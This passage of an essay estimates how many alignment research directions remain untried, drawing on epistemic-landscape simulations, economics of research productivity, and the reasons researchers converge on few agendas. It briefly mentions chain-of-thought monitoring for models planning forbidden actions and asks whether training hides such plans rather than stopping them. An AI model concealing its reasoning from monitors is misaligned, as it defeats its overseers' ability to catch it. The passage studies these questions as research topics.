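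The model applies best to how researchers divide among a field's existing agendas. In it, both methods are known from the start, and the chemists can judge each one's chances. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements that scientists make. But scientists cannot judge, even roughly, a direction that nobody has thought of, so the model cannot estimate how many such directions there are.

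Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) dropped the assumption that scientists know the chances beforehand. It represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, a combination of questions, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Simulated scientists start at random on the flat ground and move from square to square, learning an approach's worth only after they or another scientist has visited it.

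Each scientist follows one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb the slope they are on. "Followers" prefer neighbouring squares that others have found valuable, while "mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that groups of ten mavericks found both peaks 99 per cent of the time, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls needed about 6,000 rounds, and ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches that the group visited from 17 to 28 per cent, which Weisberg and Muldoon attributed partly to mavericks leading followers out of dead ends.

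*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports errors in the original code that severely impaired the mavericks' competitors. This weakens the apparently strong support for a strategy like AE Studio's, of deliberately looking where others haven't. The controls stood still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground. The followers' code used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule required "greater than", so most of them moved back and forth between two squares for the whole simulation.

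With the errors corrected, the mavericks' advantage disappeared. In groups of 100, the controls found both peaks in 42 steps on average, the followers in 52 and the mavericks in 54. After 200 steps the controls had visited 67 per cent of the worthwhile approaches, the mavericks 37 per cent and the followers 23 per cent. Adding mavericks did not help the followers either. When Alexander and colleagues recorded the two groups' progress separately, all of the gain came from approaches the mavericks visited themselves.

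One of their simulations also gives a rough check on the coverage formula. In one run, ten scientists who walked in straight lines and ignored everything they found covered 37 per cent of the grid in 500 steps. The formula predicts 39 per cent for 5,000 random visits to 10,201 squares. Scientists who instead stepped to a random neighbouring square covered only about 16 per cent on average, partly because they kept returning to squares they had just left and partly because they stopped once they found a peak. Real researchers are probably more like the second group, since a person's next project is usually close to the last one. If so, the formula overstates how much of the idea space they have covered.

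Both hills in the original model are smooth, so good approaches lie next to each other. Weisberg and Muldoon assumed this because they thought it was true of most scientific topics. Alexander and colleagues also tried rugged landscapes, where the value of changing one belief depends on many of the scientist's other beliefs. There, scientists who copied each other's successful changes did no better than scientists who worked alone. Copying helped when similar approaches had similar worth, and in one such case it cut the average time to finish from 994 steps to 508. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the shape of the landscape, and that this shape may be unknowable for real research.

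The same uncertainty applies to aim. If good alignment directions cluster, other researchers can use one success to decide where to look next, and their aim should improve as results accumulate. If researchers can learn little about a direction's worth from its neighbours, aim may stay close to 1 however talented they are.

Later models have not produced a general rule about how many scientists should avoid well-explored ground. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015) argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's preference for explorers came from implausible modelling choices. In its own landscape model, a mix of explorers and followers can be beneficial. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen 2016) finds that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is hard enough. Alignment may well be hard enough, but the model gives no threshold for checking this.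 *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduces Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language and shows that they are sensitive to small changes in the rules the simulated scientists follow.

Weisberg and Muldoon also assumed that research is free and that every visit is perfectly informative. Alexander and colleagues point out in a footnote that, without the second assumption, mavericks might miss a peak for a very long time if an earlier visitor misjudged it, because they avoid ground that others have explored. In the example above, researchers who never repeated a direction left 358 good ones unrecognised for the same reason.

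None of these models can estimate the coverage of a real field, because the modeller decides in advance which approaches exist and how much each is worth.

### Known inputs and guesses

For AI alignment, only the total effort is based on anything like a count. The table starts from the case with 1,600 attempts, 5,000 directions, 500 good ones and an aim of 10, which leaves 93 good directions untried. Each row changes only one input from that case.

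| Input | Basis | Range | Good directions untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years so far | Estimates from head counts | 2,500 to 15,700 | 134 to 0 |
| Researcher-years per attempt | Guess | 1 to 4 | 17 to 215 |
| Number of directions, a tenth of them good | Guess | 500 to 50,000 | 0 to 4,225 |
| Aim | Guess | 1 to 50 | 363 to 33 |

Better head counts would help, since the highest estimate of effort leaves almost nothing untried in this example. They would also need to separate alignment from the rest of technical AI safety. But varying the assumed size of the idea space produces by far the widest range of results, and no head count can narrow that range.

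The chance that an attempt reveals a good direction's worth is also a guess. One could estimate it by finding directions that researchers abandoned but that later succeeded, and counting the attempts each one took. Such a study would leave out directions that nobody returned to, so it would tend to overestimate the chance.

Aim is even harder to measure, because researchers cannot infer it from a field's success rate alone. In the example with an aim of 10, about 53 per cent of all attempts go to good directions. Blind search would produce the same percentage in a space where 53 per cent of the directions were good. The two fields would have the same success rate, but the first would have 93 good directions left to try and the second about 1,900. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to try a sample of the directions they had passed over.

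## Why ideas get harder to find, and where new ones come from

In the coverage calculations, the idea space was fixed and every good direction was equally good. In practice, some good directions are much better than others, researchers try to pursue the best ones first, and new directions keep appearing. Economists have studied how this affects the resources needed for progress, mostly using data on industrial research. Their results are the main evidence that good ideas become scarcer as a field matures, although they support a narrower claim.

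### Beating the best idea so far

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, showed how each advance can take more research than the last even if researchers pick ideas at random. In his model, an idea counts as an advance only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. The first idea always counts. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, and the nth has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, because the best of n random draws is equally likely to be any of them.

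Suppose each idea's quality is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very good. When a draw beats the record, it does so by 1 on average, however high the record is. The nth draw has a 1/n chance of beating the record, so it adds 1/n to the expected best. After n draws, the expected best is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Draws so far | Expected best | Gain from ten more draws |
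|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.01 |

For large n the sum is close to ln n + 0.58, so each further unit of quality requires about 2.7 times as many total draws as the last. The pool of undiscovered ideas doesn't get worse in this model, and the thousandth idea is as good on average as the first. Progress takes more draws only because the best idea so far is harder to beat.

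Kortum used a Pareto distribution, under which each advance is on average a constant percentage improvement. Productivity then rises with total past research raised to a small power. He noted that estimates of this power are generally below 0.1, so doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by 7 per cent at most. He wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold, a figure from the published version of his paper, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997).

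Growth in a field can hide this effect. McAleese's staff count implies about 1,600 attempts in technical AI safety so far and 310 more each year. If each attempt were a draw from the exponential distribution, a year's work now would raise the expected value of the best attempt by about 0.18. With a constant staff, the yearly gain would fall to about 0.06 within ten years. If the field kept growing by 21 per cent a year, the gain would stay at about 0.19, and researchers might conclude that ideas were not getting harder to find.

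The model suits products like computer chips, where a manufacturer has little use for the second-best design. It suits alignment less well, because a developer can use several safeguards together. If every idea with a quality above 3 were useful alongside the others, a randomly drawn idea would have a 5 per cent chance of being useful, whether it was the first or the thousandth.

Kortum's economy also contains many products, each with its own record, and his researchers cannot choose which one to work on. He acknowledged that a real researcher might prefer products that had seen little progress. People look for neglected research directions for the same reason. This reasoning is appealing in the model because the first idea for an untouched product is always an advance. But Kortum assumed that consumers want every product equally, whereas an advance in a neglected research direction may be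 in something that nobody needs.

### Taking the best first, learning and duplication

Real researchers do have some aim, so they take the easiest and best ideas first, and later ones take more work. This is *depletion*, which economists also call fishing out. The earlier example, with 5,000 directions, 500 of them good, and an aim of 10, showed a mild version. The first 100 attempts reach 50 good directions, or one for every two attempts. The last 100 of the 1,600 attempts reach only about 10 new ones, or one for nearly every ten attempts. The effort needed would rise more steeply if the good directions differed in quality or difficulty and researchers could tell which were better or easier.

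The economist Benjamin Jones gave another reason why ideas get harder to find, the *burden of knowledge*. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) summarises his evidence that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were getting larger. If a career lasts 40 years and the time needed for learning rises from five years to ten, the productive part shrinks from 35 years to 30, or by 14 per cent. That is far too small on its own to explain the declines that Bloom and colleagues report.

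Newcomers to alignment still seem able to learn enough of the field's own literature quickly, since they start doing research during fellowships of a few months. But much of what an alignment researcher needs to know comes from older fields, such as formal methods.

Duplication is a third reason new ideas take more effort to find. If two teams try the same thing without knowing it, the second adds less than the first. Economists represent this by making the output of ideas proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ is usually below 1. With λ at 3/4, doubling the researchers produces 68 per cent more ideas instead of 100. Bloom and colleagues point out that nobody agrees on the right value. It may be lower when a field expands suddenly than when it grows gradually, and some economists have considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers help each other.

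A field's age is only a rough guide to these effects. Depletion depends on the total number of attempts, so a field that has had ten members since 2000 may have used up few of its ideas. The burden of knowledge depends on how much a newcomer must learn, which tends to grow as a field ages but can shrink when someone writes a good textbook or finds a method that makes old results irrelevant. Duplication depends on how many people are working at the same time and how well they keep in touch, so it can be severe in a field's first year. Technical AI safety's short history suggests less depletion and a lighter burden of knowledge, but its rapid growth raises the risk of duplication, particularly when thousands of new fellows are choosing projects in the same year.

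### The measurements by Bloom and colleagues

The best-known evidence that these effects matter comes from chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues define *research productivity* as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers trying to increase it. If 1,000 researchers make chip density grow by 35 per cent a year, and later it takes 2,000 to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved.

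"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" seldom counts researchers directly. For most of its cases, it divides research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A less able recruit on a lower salary therefore counts as less than one researcher.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They added up the semiconductor research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment manufacturers, and found that the research effort behind this steady growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (2020) gives the same figure.

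| Quantity | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
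| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The size of these falls depends heavily on what Bloom and colleagues counted as research. The crop figures include only work on better seeds. When they added research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall for corn shrank from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose by about two thirds. For cancer and heart disease, they measured effort by the number of publications on clinical trials. When they instead counted all medical publications on cancer, the fall for cancer shrank from 5-fold to 1.2-fold.

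Research productivity does not always decline steadily. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006.

Undercounting early work can also exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of semiconductor research spending in 1971, so anyone who followed Intel alone would calculate a 347-fold fall. Bloom and colleagues avoided this by including now-forgotten firms. The same mistake would be easy to make in AI safety, where McAleese has repeatedly had to raise his counts for earlier years.

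"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" looks at the whole economy because falling research productivity within each industry would matter less if new industries kept replacing old ones. Growth would then come from shifts between technologies, such as from steam to electricity to semiconductors, which a study of any one technology would miss. But economic growth has been steady or falling since the 1930s while research effort has risen 23-fold, so the new industries that appeared throughout that period have not been enough to keep research productivity constant.

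### What counts as an idea

These results depend on the assumption that an idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how much this assumption matters by measuring the same progress in computer chips in two ways. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive over that period if an idea adds a fixed *number* of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage.

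Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They call their definition convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Readers outside economics have often taken the paper to answer a more dramatic question, whether the world is running out of ideas.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes from case to case. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured years of life gained instead of percentage growth because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. But crop yields have also risen in a roughly straight line, and for those they still used percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues conclude that choosing the definition to fit past progress guarantees a constant output of ideas, so research productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

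The inconsistency is real, but the method does not fix the answer in advance. Research productivity for cotton rose on the broader measure even though research effort had increased, and productivity for cancer rose for a decade before it fell.

In a short comment, *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues used it to test an assumption in many growth models, that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate. They found good evidence against that assumption. But people in other fields have no reason to adopt the same benchmark, and it would make little sense in alignment. Li and colleagues' confession training already scored 0.98 out of 1 for detection, so later methods cannot and need not improve on that score by 35 per cent a year.

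### Counting patents instead

A more direct test is to count ideas instead of measuring growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to almost all private US firms from 1977 onwards. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had risen to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s.

Kortum's model started from evidence that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues also found a fall among firms listed on the stock market, which economists usually study because their data are public, but it disappeared when they included all other firms. They also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar rose and then fell, but ended above their starting point.

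They then estimated what happened when a given firm increased its research budget. In the late 1970s, spending 10 per cent more was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6 per cent more. Both figures are well below 10 per cent, so in both periods extra money bought fewer patents than the same amount spent before it. But these diminishing returns did not get worse as knowledge accumulated, which looks more like duplication, or a shortage of good staff, than a depletion of ideas.

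If firms are still finding ideas, something else must explain the disappointing growth. An article in Asterisk magazine gives the example of a company that develops better seeds which farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and judged by Bloom and colleagues' method, the plant breeders would seem to have run out of ideas. Fort and colleagues found that firms with more new patents grew faster, that this link had not weakened, and that other factors common to all firms had pulled growth down since the early 2000s.

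Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas may have become harder to find even if patented ones have not. According to *Asterisk*, the 2025 version of their paper found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen. The magazine attributes this to markets that no longer reward innovation, but investors would also pay less for patents if the ideas in them had become less useful. The dispute therefore remains open. Both papers could be right, because people can keep producing new ideas at the same cost while each idea adds less to growth.

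### Research productivity in alignment

The obvious ways to repeat these measurements in alignment give poor results. One could count papers per researcher, as Fort and colleagues did. Between 2019 and 2025, accepted safety papers at the three main conferences rose about 83-fold, while McAleese's growth rate implies that technical staff roughly tripled. Those figures would make each researcher about 26 times as productive, but most of the papers came from people McAleese's list leaves out.

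One could follow Bloom and colleagues by tracking progress on a test, such as the share of hidden objectives an auditor detects. But scores have a ceiling, so their percentage growth must slow as they approach it, however many ideas people have. Researchers usually respond by making a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The models being tested also change, and an auditing method that works on this year's model may fail on next year's without having become any worse. Moore's law is unusual in having a single measure that stayed meaningful for 40 years.

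A more promising approach might be to pick one narrow task and record how many researcher-years each successive improvement took. Progress and effort would then at least be measured on the same task. We would still learn little about the rest of alignment, because the effort needed for each improvement can rise in every existing line of work while new lines open elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues turned to the whole economy for the same reason.

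### Rising costs and remaining ideas

Even if someone found that research productivity in alignment had fallen 18-fold, as it did in semiconductors, the number of good directions left would depend on why it fell.

- If the stock of good directions is fixed and researchers' aim stays the same, the yield of each attempt is proportional to the number of good directions still untried. An 18-fold fall would then mean that about 6 per cent of them remain. That is 28 if there were originally 500, and about 2,800 if there were 50,000.
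- If Kortum's model is right, the supply of undiscovered ideas has not shrunk at all. Researchers have found some very good ones, and the rest are hard to beat.
- If the cause is duplication or the burden of knowledge, the untried directions are as good as before. Researchers are spending their time repeating each other or catching up.

A rising cost per idea is therefore evidence that few good ideas remain only if there is also a reason to favour the first explanation and some estimate of how many ideas there were to begin with. Bloom and colleagues seem to accept this. In an article for managers, quoted by Guzey and colleagues, they described signs that new concepts "have not been depleted", although original ideas had become more expensive to find.

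A pattern of steady effort per new idea is equally poor evidence that many ideas remain. If a field has exactly 100 good directions, everyone can recognise them, and each takes two researcher-years to try, the hundredth takes no more effort than the first, even though none are left after it.

This distinction separates two versions of the argument from a small, young field. Nanda's claim about low-hanging fruit is about how much work it takes to find a good direction, so evidence about research productivity is directly relevant to it. That evidence has little bearing on AE Studio's claim that the space of plausible directions is vast and mostly unexplored, which is about how many directions there are. In the example with an aim of 10, 93 good directions remain after 1,600 attempts, but finding a new one takes about 19 researcher-years, up from four. Someone with a two-year grant would therefore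 be unlikely to find one, even though many remain.

### How new directions open

Kortum's model assumes that the pool of possible ideas stays the same, which is its least realistic part. He kept the model simple on purpose, and suggested that a later version could let successful research create general knowledge that improves the ideas still to be found. Even a small improvement has a large effect. After 1,000 draws from a pool with a mean quality of 1, the next draw has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record. If a new tool raises the mean to 2, the chance rises to about 1 in 36.

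*A search theoretic model of productivity, science and innovation* proposes that manufacturers that draw more on science search a more novel set of ideas, and so are more likely to find an improvement, even outside traditional science-based industries like drugs and chemicals.

Breakthrough patents in the United States surged during the personal computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, dropped sharply, and had begun to recover by the end of the data. Fort and colleagues suggest that a new technology produces a temporary burst of ideas, which levels off as the technology matures. This would reconcile their results with the declines Bloom and colleagues found within individual industries.

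Most of the new ideas came from other industries. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, when information firms, such as software and telecommunications companies, held 37 per cent. An economist who studied only manufacturers would have missed most of the new breakthroughs. Similarly, an alignment researcher who sees one agenda producing fewer ideas has learned little about agendas that depend on different tools.

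New directions also come from combining old ones. Fort and colleagues cite work on the pharmaceutical industry in which chemists discovered fewer new functional groups of molecules but made up for it with drugs that combined known ones. Adding one building block to 100 existing ones creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples. If one triple in a hundred were a real and distinct research direction, a single new method would open about 50 directions, though only some would be good. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on such combinations. In his theory, people's capacity to develop ideas limits long-run progress, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast for them to run out.

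Alignment research gained a new building block when AI developers began training models to reason in writing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022, and some had already asked whether the written steps reflected how a model reached its answer. But the new training made the reasoning longer and more useful to the model, so reading it became a much more plausible way to catch a model planning something it shouldn't.

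Several directions opened as a result. One is to measure how reliably a second model can spot a dangerous plan in the text. Another is to test whether penalising bad reasoning stops the plans or only stops the model from writing them down. A third is to keep the reasoning readable when developers have commercial reasons to shorten it. Each could occupy a few people for a year or more. None was open in 2020, so anyone arguing from how little work people had done by then would have missed them.

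### The balance between opening and taking up

A field's supply of untried good directions therefore depends on how fast new ones open as well as how fast researchers take them up. Let U be the number open at the start of a year, a the number that open during the year, and s the share of the open stock that researchers take up in that time. The next year begins with U − sU + a. The stock stops changing when sU equals a, which gives a long-run level of

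U* = a/s.

If 50 good directions open each year and researchers take up 20 per cent of the open ones each year, the number of open directions settles at 250. Researchers then take up 50 a year, about one in six of the 310 yearly attempts that McAleese's count implies. The 50 and the 20 per cent are invented, but the result is at least possible.

The stock moves towards this level whether it starts above or below it. A field that starts with the 93 untried good directions of the earlier example would have about 199 after five years and 233 after ten. A field that starts with 500 would lose half of its surplus over the level in about three years. After ten years at these rates, only 11 per cent of any initial surplus or shortage remains. This is a problem for the argument from youth, because the formula for the level does not include the field's history. An old field can have more left to try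 than a young one if it gains new directions faster.

Size still matters, since more researchers can take up a larger share of the stock each year. If the field doubled and s rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the long-run stock would fall to 125 unless new directions also opened twice as fast. They might, because alignment researchers create some new directions themselves by inventing methods that others can apply or combine. But many new directions come from companies that build new models for commercial reasons, and how fast these directions open depends little on how many people work on safety.

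*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post about economic growth, describes a similar balance for the whole economy. Ideas become harder to find while people become better at finding them, and growth depends on which effect is stronger. The post infers that improvement has generally been stronger, because growth has usually accelerated over the long run of history. Two centuries of industrial growth are weak evidence about a field whose inputs have changed so much in five years, but they are a reason not to assume that the growing difficulty must outweigh the improvement.

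Some directions also become obsolete before anyone pursues them. A new model may make the question irrelevant, or a developer may solve the problem as a by-product of other work. If a share d of open directions expires each year, the long-run number of open directions becomes a/(s + d).

| Good directions opening each year | Share taken up each year | Share expiring each year | Long-run number open |
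|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 250 |
| 50 | 40% | 0% | 125 |
| 100 | 40% | 0% | 250 |
| 50 | 20% | 5% | 200 |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 125 |

In the last row, half of all good directions expire before anyone tries them. These can fairly be counted as missed opportunities but not as current openings.

Work on written reasoning could become obsolete in this way. If developers switched to models that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, researchers would have little text to monitor. Sparse autoencoders went through a milder version of the same cycle. Nanda did not include them in his 2022 list, and by 2025 he thought they were overrated.

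The risk that a research direction will become irrelevant affects people already working on it as well as those still choosing one. If 20 per cent of directions become irrelevant each year, a two-year project has a 64 per cent chance of still being relevant when it ends. A new direction may have fewer competitors than an older one, but it may also become irrelevant sooner if it depends on a feature of one generation of models.

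## Why researchers gather on a few agendas

The share of open directions that researchers take up each year depends on how many researchers there are and how widely they spread out. A thousand people who all join the same agenda take up only one direction. *Convergence* means researchers gathering on a few directions, whatever the reason. AE Studio presumes that alignment has a lot of convergence when it complains about consensus agendas.

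### How concentrated the field is

A language model picked out 2,328 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019 and sorted them into 17 topics. The counts give a rough measure of how research is spread across those topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
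| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics together | 267 | 11% |

Alignment training changes a model's behaviour through further training. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. The five largest topics account for 81 per cent of the papers.

The *effective number* of topics measures this unevenness as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It would be 17 if all seventeen topics were the same size, and 1 if every paper were about interpretability. For the actual shares it is 6.1, so the papers are about as concentrated as they would be in a field with six equal topics. Two papers picked at random have roughly a one in six chance of sharing a topic.

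The result depends on how one defines the topics. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming both involve attacking models, and treating them as one topic lowers the effective number to 5.1. Splitting interpretability into three equal parts raises it to 9.0. The topics are also much broader than research directions. The 657 interpretability papers could cover fifty directions or be mostly variations on sparse autoencoders, and the effective number would be the same.

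The boundaries between some topics are vague. The data also cover only accepted conference papers, so they partly reflect what reviewers at those conferences like. Only five of the papers are mainly about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study them.

Some researchers think the concentration is worse than a list of topics suggests. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a short post on LessWrong, wrote that almost nobody was working on alignment in the strict sense of making superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. The only exceptions they could name were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. Most other people in AI safety, they wrote, did less direct work such as capability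 tests, risk assessments, control and policy. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to "superintelligent alignment". Neither works on alignment, and they took no position on whether people doing the less direct work were making a mistake.

Commenters on *PSA* disputed what it counted as direct alignment work. One estimated that a few hundred people do such work, counting research on supervision methods, interpretability and how models generalise from their training. Another asked why the list included ARC's ambitious form of interpretability but nobody who was building on existing interpretability methods. The underlying disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. If they won't, nearly all the conference papers share one mistaken assumption, and the field has converged far more than an effective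 number of 6.1 indicates.

### Funders, mentors and tools

Few philanthropic funders support this work. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. When one organisation makes most of the grants, its staff's opinions about what is promising affect much of the field. Applicants may also propose what they expect the staff to like.

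But a single funder could deliberately support several unpopular directions, much as the best split in Kitcher's example puts nearly half the chemists on the less promising method. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of those with available full text. The true share is probably higher, because the search for funders covered only the first part of each paper's acknowledgements. Even so, grants can hardly explain why so many academics without such funding chose the same topics.

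Mentors may have more influence than funders, since they often choose the project itself. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers, but its researchers appear as co-authors or have another affiliation on 107. Much of the difference comes from company researchers working with and mentoring people elsewhere. In a fellowship, newcomers usually choose among projects or interests that the mentors have described. If 30 mentors each take five fellows, the programme adds 150 people to the field but perhaps only 30 directions. Some fellows will later become mentors and pass on what they learned.

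The MATS fellowship led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation. Its defenders argue that fellows meet people from a dozen other subfields and can change direction afterwards. That is plausible, although the need for quick results may limit how far they move. A MATS employee wrote that researchers should not have to compete for short grants so early in their careers, and wanted funding to let some of them explore for one or two years.

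Shared tools also attract researchers to the directions they support. TransformerLens, for example, spares interpretability researchers from writing much of the code that reads and changes a model's internal activity. Suppose a good library reduces the work needed for an attempt from two years of one researcher's time to six months. A researcher who wants the most successes per year should then choose a direction without such a library only if an attempt there is more than four times as likely to succeed.

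Joining an established agenda can be sensible for each researcher but bad for the field. The first person to enter a direction without tools has to build them, and much of the benefit goes to people who come later. Academic careers reward papers more reliably than software, so a promising direction may stay empty because nobody wants to spend a year building tools that mostly help others.

### Working where the light is

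John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a harsher explanation in his LessWrong post *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they can make progress on them, whether or not the problems matter. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

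Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. In Wentworth's view, neither has solved anything important, but only Bob remains in technical research.

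Selection of this kind can concentrate a field quickly even if newcomers have no preference for easy problems. Suppose 100 people start on hard directions and 100 on easy ones, and that each year half of those on hard directions leave, as do a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years about 12 people remain on the hard directions and 73 on the easy ones, so 85 per cent of those still in the field are doing easy work.

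Wentworth adds that people flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to start on it, then find reasons to do something else. He also suggests that companies adopt whichever view of alignment is most compatible with continuing to build AI. A company that picked its safety agenda this way would hire people to work on it, and their results would make the agenda look more established.

Wentworth's post offers an explanation for streetlighting, but he says he takes the pattern itself as given and does not aim to persuade researchers who disagree. He also admits that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He partly blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks bring in undergraduates without enough technical training. This seems to be out of date or wrong, since a reply from MATS stated that only about a fifth of its recent fellows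 were undergraduates.

Several other commenters challenged the idea that leaving a hard problem early shows good judgement. One thought the objections to eliciting latent knowledge and debate were far from conclusive, and that researchers too often stop at the first obstacle. Another thought that sticking with a doomed approach had probably done as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to agendas from 2018 that have made little progress since. A third defended the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because he has some chance of finding them there.

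### Agreeing for good reasons

An agenda may be popular because it is good, since researchers with good judgment tend to choose the same directions. Its popularity is stronger evidence of its quality if those researchers formed their opinions independently.

Suppose each researcher who studies two agendas has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the better one. If 100 people judge independently, the chance that most of them prefer the worse agenda is less than one in ten thousand. Now suppose they choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. If the first two people agree, the third should follow them even if she privately disagrees, because two judgements outweigh her one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the crowd ends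 up on the worse agenda is then 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent.

Researchers may join an agenda because others already have, which economists call an information cascade. An agenda with 100 supporters could rest on 100 separate judgements or only two, and the number of supporters doesn't show which. Alignment researchers publish reasons for their choices and argue about them at length, which should make blind copying less common. But a newcomer with three months to pick a project can't examine every argument, and may reasonably trust whoever seems to have done so.

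Some work also needs many people. One laboratory's finding about a model's internal features is more credible once others have repeated it on different models, and an evaluation is more useful when several developers run it. The tenth attempt in directions like these could be worth more than the first, as with Kitcher's methods that need a critical mass.

Researchers may also converge because they are responding to the same changes in AI. A commenter on *PSA* argued that practical work on current models looks more attractive as AI improves, because the problems researchers can study now get closer to the long-run problems they worried about. Another attributed the slump in theoretical alignment to the success of language models, which companies built without first developing a theory of intelligence. If so, part of the convergence is a response to evidence, although if researchers drew the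 wrong conclusion from that evidence, many of them would be making the same mistake.

### The cost in coverage

Convergence leaves more directions untried, whatever its cause. Suppose researchers make 200 attempts in an idea space of 100 directions. If they choose at random, the coverage formula gives an untried share of e^(−2), or about 14 directions. If 80 per cent of the attempts instead go to ten popular directions, the other 90 share the remaining 40 attempts. The expected untried share of those 90 is then e^(−40/90), or 64 per cent, which is about 58 directions.

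How much this matters depends on where the good directions are. The table assumes that 20 of the 100 directions are good and that, as in an earlier example, an attempt at a good direction shows that it is good only 30 per cent of the time.

| Where the 200 attempts go | Good directions untried | Good directions not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| 80% to ten directions, 2 of them good | 11.5 | 15.8 |
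| 80% to ten directions, 5 of them good | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| 80% to ten directions, all of them good | 6.4 | 8.8 |

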